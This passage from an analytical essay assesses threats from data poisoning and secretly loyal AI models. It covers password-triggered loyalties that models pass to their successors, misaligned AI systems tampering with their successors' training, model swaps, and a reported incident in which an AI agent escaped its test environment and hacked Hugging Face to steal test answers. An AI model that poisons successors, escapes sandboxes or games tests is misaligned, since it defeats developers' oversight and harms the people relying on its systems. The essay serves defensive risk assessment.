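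| Loyalty with a password | Pursues a hidden goal after it sees the password | An insider introduces the password, copies of the model pass it on to each other, and they tamper with their successors |
| Password that removes safety limits | Obeys any instruction that follows the password | An insider uses the obedient model to plant a loyalty in later models |

Davidson finds the last attack much less worrying than the others but thinks it may be harder to defend against, because the model only has to learn to drop its restrictions. An insider might also use the password on the AI systems that are supposed to report suspicious behaviour.

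All three routes depend on a model helping to build its successors, so Davidson thinks these attacks could become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. While people still do most of that research, a poisoned model can cause harm while it is in use, but the developer will replace it within months or years and may train the next one on clean data. Once AI systems do the research, a model secretly loyal to an attacker can poison the next model itself. The attacker then needs to succeed only once, and the loyalty can pass to far more powerful models.

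In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Banerjee agrees that automated AI research will probably be the first threshold reached, but he thinks superhuman persuasion or control of robots could also be enough. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes autonomous military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup for the head of the project that built them. Such robots would be dangerous even if they didn't train their successors.

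Passing a loyalty on is also risky for the attacker. If each generation of models has an 80% chance of passing it on undetected, the chance that it survives five generations is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

The 80% figure is invented, and more capable models might become better at hiding a secret loyalty. But the loyalty has to survive every training run and audit without the developer ever catching it. Banerjee adds that the attacker would have to train the model to resist later changes to its goals.

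### Doubts about whether a loyalty would work

An attacker who wants a loyal AI needs to be sure that the model has the goals they tried to give it, a problem AI developers haven't solved for their own models. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an online essay from 2026, describes how an attacker could hand power to a model they wrongly believe is loyal. A cautious government might not take that risk, but the essay warns that some people would accept a 90% chance of losing control for a 10% chance of commanding a superintelligent servant.

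Banerjee gives several reasons why a planted loyalty should be easier to defend against than a harmful goal that a model develops by accident. A planted loyalty probably affects only one company's models, so other companies' models can check their work. Human attackers can be identified and punished. And there are few people an attacker would plausibly want a model to serve. Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority candidates, such as heads of government and chief executives, and between 500 and 2,000 if you include everyone with access to training at the leading companies.

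The short list helps less than it might seem, because an auditor also has to guess when the loyalty becomes active. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 automated audits for each combination they tested. With 25 candidates and 100 possible conditions, the auditor would need

$$25 \times 100 \times 20 = 50{,}000$$

audits, or 4 million for 2,000 candidates. A leading developer could afford the first number and perhaps the second, but the results might be hard to interpret. Even when Lamerton and Roger's auditors knew both the politician and the condition, the smallest untrained model produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits. Checking one company's models with another's also depends on there being several comparable companies, and Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one will pull far ahead.

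A model can also favour someone without having been attacked. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. The company said it hadn't intended this. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models in 5,757 trials where they recommended investments for a fictional company. The models tended to favour the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, without being told to. So if an audit finds that a model favours its maker's chief executive, the bias may be an accident of training, but an executive who had it added deliberately could also claim it was an accident.

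### Insiders, from aggrieved staff to executives

Insiders matter more as the goal becomes more ambitious. An aggrieved employee can carry out ordinary sabotage alone, but a state that wants hidden control benefits much more from a recruit who can alter data and report on the company's tests. In Davidson's two password attacks, the attacker may need an insider again to enter the password once the model is in use.

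Junior engineers may be better placed than their managers to plant a secret loyalty because, as Banerjee and Aarne note, they work directly with training data and models and attract less attention than executives. But they can go to prison for it. American law on economic espionage clearly applies if a foreign government is involved. The law is less clear if an employee with legitimate access plants a loyalty for private reasons, because no court seems to have decided whether the main computer crime statute covers this.

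A chief executive could make a model loyal to themselves, whereas an engineer might make it loyal to a state that pays them. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a model loyal to an executive could slant public debate or lobby for that executive's interests. Executives can often override security rules, give a business reason for unusual access, and influence the reviews that are supposed to catch them. Banerjee adds that executives will be among the last people AI replaces, so they would still have access after most of the researchers who might object had gone.

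Banerjee and Aarne compare this danger to the frauds at Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen. The Volkswagen case is the most relevant, because the company's diesel cars had something very like a backdoor. Their software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The cars passed for years, until outside researchers measured their emissions on the road.

The Volkswagen fraud also needed engineers to write the software, and any of them could have reported it. An executive who wanted a secretly loyal model would face the same problem today, since few executives could train one alone. Banerjee expects AI to remove this obstacle, because an executive could order an automated researcher to do the work. The executive's instructions would then be the best evidence of the attack, and Banerjee recommends monitoring what people ask such systems to do. This would work well against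 most employees, but less well against someone who has a private copy of the system or can decide who reads the logs.

Executives also might not bother with secrecy. The head of an AI company can openly decide what its models will say about politics, just as a newspaper's owner can openly set its editorial line. A secret loyalty is worth the risk only to someone who wants help with things that customers, colleagues or the government would not allow.

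### AI systems as attackers

Like Banerjee and Aarne, Davidson counts misaligned AI systems (those with goals their developers didn't intend) among the possible attackers. A misaligned system has a reason to tamper with its successor's training if it expects the new model not to share its goals. It may also have the opportunity, because AI companies use their own models to write code and increasingly to do research.

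Such a system doesn't fit neatly into either of the main types of attacker. It resembles an employee more than an intelligence service, because it has inside access but no money or organisation of its own. Unlike an employee, though, it can have copies of itself work on the same problem around the clock.

The main argument for counting an AI model as an attacker is that the same defences, such as signed files and two-person approval, are as useful against a model as against a person. The developer may also not know which of them was responsible for changing a file, since a person could have instructed the model to do it.

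Other defences against human attackers don't work against an AI system. It has no career to lose and can't go to prison, although its developers can retrain it or shut it down. Auditors can't check a list of likely beneficiaries, because its goal may not involve any person. A company that prepared only for human attackers would protect its files fairly well, but might search the finished model for the wrong thing.

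## Whether a persistent attacker would choose poisoning over other attacks

An intelligence service that wants an advantage over a foreign air force doesn't have to poison its aircraft classifier. It could steal the classifier, read the developers' email, look for paint patterns that confuse the finished system, or replace the finished model with its own. The argument that capable attackers will poison AI systems anyway seems to need four premises:

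1. The target matters enough to justify years of work.
2. Poisoning gives the attacker something that other attacks don't.
3. The expected gain exceeds the cost.
4. The attacker can bear the risk that someone will identify them.

All four conditions have to be true of the same attacker and the same target. A state might care a great deal about a weapon but be unable to reach its training data, even if it could easily poison a public dataset that matters little to it.

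### Whether the target matters enough

Governments already rely heavily on AI. According to a figure cited by Banerjee and Aarne, 64% of US federal employees use it daily or several times a week. They suggest that if North Korea learned that AI agents were speeding up the American bureaucracy, it would have a strong incentive to backdoor those agents.

However, heavy use of AI doesn't make any one model indispensable, and poisoning one model is much less useful if an agency has other developers' models check that model's work. Chatbot developers also release new versions often, so an attack that took two years to prepare might work for only a few months. A military classifier probably stays in service longer and has fewer substitutes. This premise is the easiest of the four to accept, at least for weapons and for the models that write a country's software.

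### What poisoning offers that other attacks do not

| Attack | What the attacker gets | When they know it worked | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the model | A working copy | As soon as they run it | Doesn't change the rival's system |
| Ordinary espionage | Plans, designs and messages | As soon as they read them | Doesn't change the rival's system |
| Attacking the finished system | An error, delay or breakdown | Usually at once | Needs access to the system or its inputs |
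| Model swap | A model the attacker has trained | Before the swap, by testing it | A fingerprint check can reveal it |
| Poisoning | A flaw in the developer's own model | After the next training run, or never | Uncertain and slow |

Theft can do more for the attacker than the table suggests. With a copy of the air force's classifier, the intelligence service could search for paint patterns that make the classifier mistake a fighter for an airliner. This attack, called evasion, might achieve the original goal without any change to the developer's files. The patterns could stop working when the developer retrains the classifier, but a backdoor could also stop working if the developer starts again with clean data.

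An attacker who can reach the finished system may not need poisoning either. Smith and Ingram note that an intruder can slow an AI system down or flood it with false alarms. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports a warning from the security firm Eclypsium that attackers could bias a coding model towards unsafe choices by tampering with the software or firmware (the built-in code that controls hardware) of the computers that run it. The effect would be close to that of a backdoor. Eclypsium's example is hypothetical, and the firm has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells protection for this kind of equipment.

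A state that only wants to delay a rival might find it simpler to sabotage the rival's training software than to corrupt the data. Banerjee and Aarne leave such sabotage out of their study but consider it quite plausible, especially during an intense arms race.

The strongest alternative to poisoning is a model swap, in which the attacker secretly replaces a widely used model. In the Forethought note on catastrophic poisoning, Davidson argues that if a company can't reliably prevent swaps, they are probably the easiest path to a secretly loyal AI. Davidson suspected in January 2026 that the leading companies couldn't reliably prevent them. The replacement, which might just be a model with secret instructions, would avoid the audits that the original had passed. The attacker also wouldn't have to rely on the developer's training to turn poisoned data into the intended behaviour.

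This is an informed guess, because Davidson gives no evidence about any particular company's security. A swap also has its own difficulties. The replacement has to perform as well as the original, so the attacker probably needs a copy of the original to modify. The attacker must also be able to change the systems that serve the model to customers, and the developer can catch the swap by regularly comparing the model in use with the approved version. The next release will also remove the loyal model, unless the loyal model has influenced its successor.

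Poisoning would become relatively more attractive if companies learned to prevent swaps, which are the easier attack. Davidson hopes companies will also keep tamper-proof records of all their training data, but thinks that if superhuman AI arrives within the next few years, they will most likely only prevent swaps and audit models. Attackers could then still use poisoning.

Another advantage of poisoning over a swap is that the developer itself trains, approves and delivers the harmful model. Even if the air force runs its classifier on a closed network that no intruder can reach, it will install the poisoned classifier there itself. The attacker then needs only a way to show the classifier the trigger.

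The poison can also be very hard to find. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer. Even when researchers told a language model exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it produced, the model failed to filter out the poisoned examples.

Poisoning therefore has a distinct advantage mainly for attackers who want to influence a system they can't reach once it is in use. Attackers who want information, a copy of the model or a few weeks' delay have easier options.

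### Whether the gain exceeds the cost

A state may be able to add poisoning to an operation it is already running. If its hackers have broken into an AI developer's systems to read documents, the state has already paid for the intrusion, and changing a file adds little expense.

The larger cost is what they could lose. A developer who discovers an altered file will look for the intruder, and the state may lose a valuable source of intelligence. Suppose that access to the developer's network is worth $20 million in future intelligence, and that tampering adds a 30% chance of losing it. Tampering then costs the state $6 million on average. In the earlier example with invented chances, an attacker who was already inside still had to succeed at copying, building and replacing, which had a combined chance of

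$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.14$$

A successful attack would therefore have to be worth at least

$$\frac{\$6\ \text{million}}{0.14} \approx \$43\ \text{million}$$

before the state had spent anything on a surrogate model. A backdoor in an enemy's air defences could be worth far more than that. A slightly less accurate chatbot almost certainly wouldn't be.

The gain from poisoning also has to compare well with the gain from other uses of the same people and tools. Most criminals are therefore unlikely to poison advanced models, since they can already make money from ransomware. The comparison matters less for a large intelligence service, which can steal one model, spy on a second developer and poison a third. Smaller states would have to choose, and most would probably choose something with quicker results.

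### Whether the attacker can bear the risk of identification

Poisoning seems easy to deny. A wrong label looks like a mistake, and the developer may have deleted the relevant access logs by the time the model fails. States have also risked being identified in much more conspicuous attacks. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, destructive software that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The United States charged six officers three years later, but the charges have little practical effect on them if they stay in Russia.

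On the other hand, what a backdoor does can reveal who planted it. If drones ignore every vehicle that carries one army's mark, investigators can guess who was responsible without forensic evidence. A secret loyalty is even more incriminating, because an investigator who works out whom the model serves has found the main suspect. An attacker could plant a loyalty to somebody else to frame them, but would then lose the benefit of a loyal model.

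Governments also tend to forgive spying more readily than sabotage. In 2015, after hackers stole millions of personnel records from the US government, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said you had to "kind of salute" the Chinese for it. Spying can still have consequences, and the United States expelled ten Russian diplomats after the SolarWinds attack. But a government that found a backdoor in its weapons might reasonably treat it as preparation for war and respond much more severely.

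A state that expects its poison to go undetected has little reason to fear retaliation, so better detection would strengthen deterrence as well as stop some attacks. Deterrence is weakest against a state that plans to use its backdoor on the first day of a war, when its identity will be obvious anyway.

### What the public record contains

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an intruder breaking into an AI developer and replacing its training files, though a few incidents resemble part of such an attack.

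According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an intruder entered the model-sharing site in July 2026 through a malicious dataset. The dataset made the computer that processed it run the intruder's code, rather than teaching a model anything false. The intruder then stole credentials and reached a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. That finding doesn't cover the internal datasets, though the intruder may have been able to read them without being able to change them.

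Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model was behind it. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that the attacker was an AI agent whose hacking ability OpenAI was testing. It had escaped from its test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Anyone who had blamed a foreign government for this seemingly patient campaign would have been wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about attributing attacks in general.

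Another breach affected Mercor, a company that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Such a supplier would be an excellent place to insert poison, but *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) describes exposed data and possible extortion, not altered data. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected by malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting programs to AI services, so the hackers may not have chosen it for its training data. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, later claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's files.

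The closest case of sabotage during training involves an insider who allegedly changed code. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and then sued for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). ByteDance alleged that the intern had tampered with a model training project for two months because of a grievance over how the company allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). Fortune (2024) mentions social media posts that put the damage as high as $10 million, but ByteDance said its official projects were unaffected. Even if every allegation is true, the intern was an aggrieved insider rather than a persistent attacker, and the alleged method wasn't data poisoning.

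Most other known cases at AI companies involve stolen information. In early 2023, hackers got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that the hackers are not believed to have reached any training data.

In October 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. Officials believe it was meant to capture conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Staff found the device plugged into the back of a television about two days after someone installed it, according to Kanchwala's *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (2026). The engineer is presumed innocent unless convicted.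 Conversations about a company's technology could help someone prepare a poisoning attack, for example by revealing how the company cleans its data, but there is no public sign that anyone used these recordings that way.

**Some claims go further than the evidence.** Hershkovitz writes that investigators have traced several recent poisoning incidents to contractors and private firms aligned with states. The incidents supposedly involved public model repositories and "AI middleware", software that connects models to other programs. He doesn't name any of them, and judging by their titles, none of the six works in his footnote investigates a real incident: the 2017 paper that introduced backdoors (too old to document a recent incident), an experiment with attacks on database software, two surveys of research, NIST's classification of attacks, and a law journal article about big data and national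 security.

Hershkovitz names two real cases of states working through others, but neither was an attack on an AI developer. One is NotPetya, which destroyed data on ordinary computers. His source for it is the announcement of charges against Russian military officers. The other is a group of pro-Chinese Wikipedia editors. He names no victim or investigator for his claim about contractors, so it shouldn't count as evidence that such attacks have happened.

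Some threat reports may also be invented. AI Security Wire's *NightShade APT* profiles a state-sponsored group that has supposedly attacked AI training since 2025. The article includes convincing details, such as an estimate that the group altered 2 to 3% of the batches at a data labelling company over four months, but it names no victim and cites no source. It also credits the group with inserting altered models in at least two confirmed incidents, but neither of the two incidents it describes, the attack on the labelling company and the theft of a programmer's account, involved an altered model. The group also has the same name as the tool that artists use to protect their pictures. The group may still exist, but the profile is uncorroborated, and other websites repeating it wouldn't make it more reliable.

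### What the lack of a confirmed case proves

If nobody has reported a successful attack, that is some evidence that none has happened. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely an attack would be to come to light. Let $p$ be the probability that there has been such an attack, as estimated before looking at the public record, and let $d$ be the chance that the public would have heard about it by now. By Bayes' rule, the probability after finding no report is

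$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{no report}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose that $p$ is 20%. If such attacks come to light only 10% of the time, the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8} \approx 18\%$$

If they come to light 80% of the time, it falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8} \approx 5\%$$

Suppose 20 of 100 possible worlds contain an attack. If 10% of attacks become public, 18 remain secret, and a person who has heard of no attack could be in any of those 18 worlds or the 80 without one. If 80% become public, only four remain secret.

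The lower figure seems closer to the truth for a subtle backdoor. Before the public can learn of one, somebody has to notice that the model is misbehaving, trace the problem to altered data, and then decide to publish. If these steps have chances of 50%, 50% and 40%, the chance of all three is

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.1$$

Companies don't always publish what they find. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 breach, but the public learned of it from the press the following year.

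Fast16, the program that silently falsified engineers' calculations, is an extreme example of how long sabotage can stay hidden. It dates from 2005, but its purpose became public only in 2026 (SentinelLABS, *fast16*, 2026). Someone had uploaded its main file to VirusTotal almost ten years earlier, and even in 2026 only one antivirus product there flagged it. The name had also appeared in a 2017 leak of material from the US National Security Agency, with the note "nothing to see here" for the agency's hackers. So the lack of known cases in 2015 didn't mean that nobody was doing this kind of thing.

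One program that stayed hidden for 21 years is not evidence of how many others investigators found quickly. Crude sabotage of a model would probably become known much more often than a backdoor, because the developer would notice the loss of quality. The chance of exposure also increases with time, so a lack of reported attacks from 2025 will be stronger evidence in 2035 that none happened than it is now.

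The public record probably overstates how common theft is relative to poisoning, because extortionists announce what they have stolen to get paid, while poisoners need their victims to notice nothing. For any $d$ above zero, the absence of reports still lowers the probability of an attack, even if only slightly, so it isn't a sign that skilled attackers are at work. Someone who thinks $d$ is small should therefore barely change their opinion, and should base it on the four premises.

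Banerjee and Aarne recommend a centre where AI developers and national security agencies can share information about threats. If developers reported every unexplained change in their training data to the centre, members could learn much more from a year without incidents. The public would learn less, since it would hear only what members chose to release.
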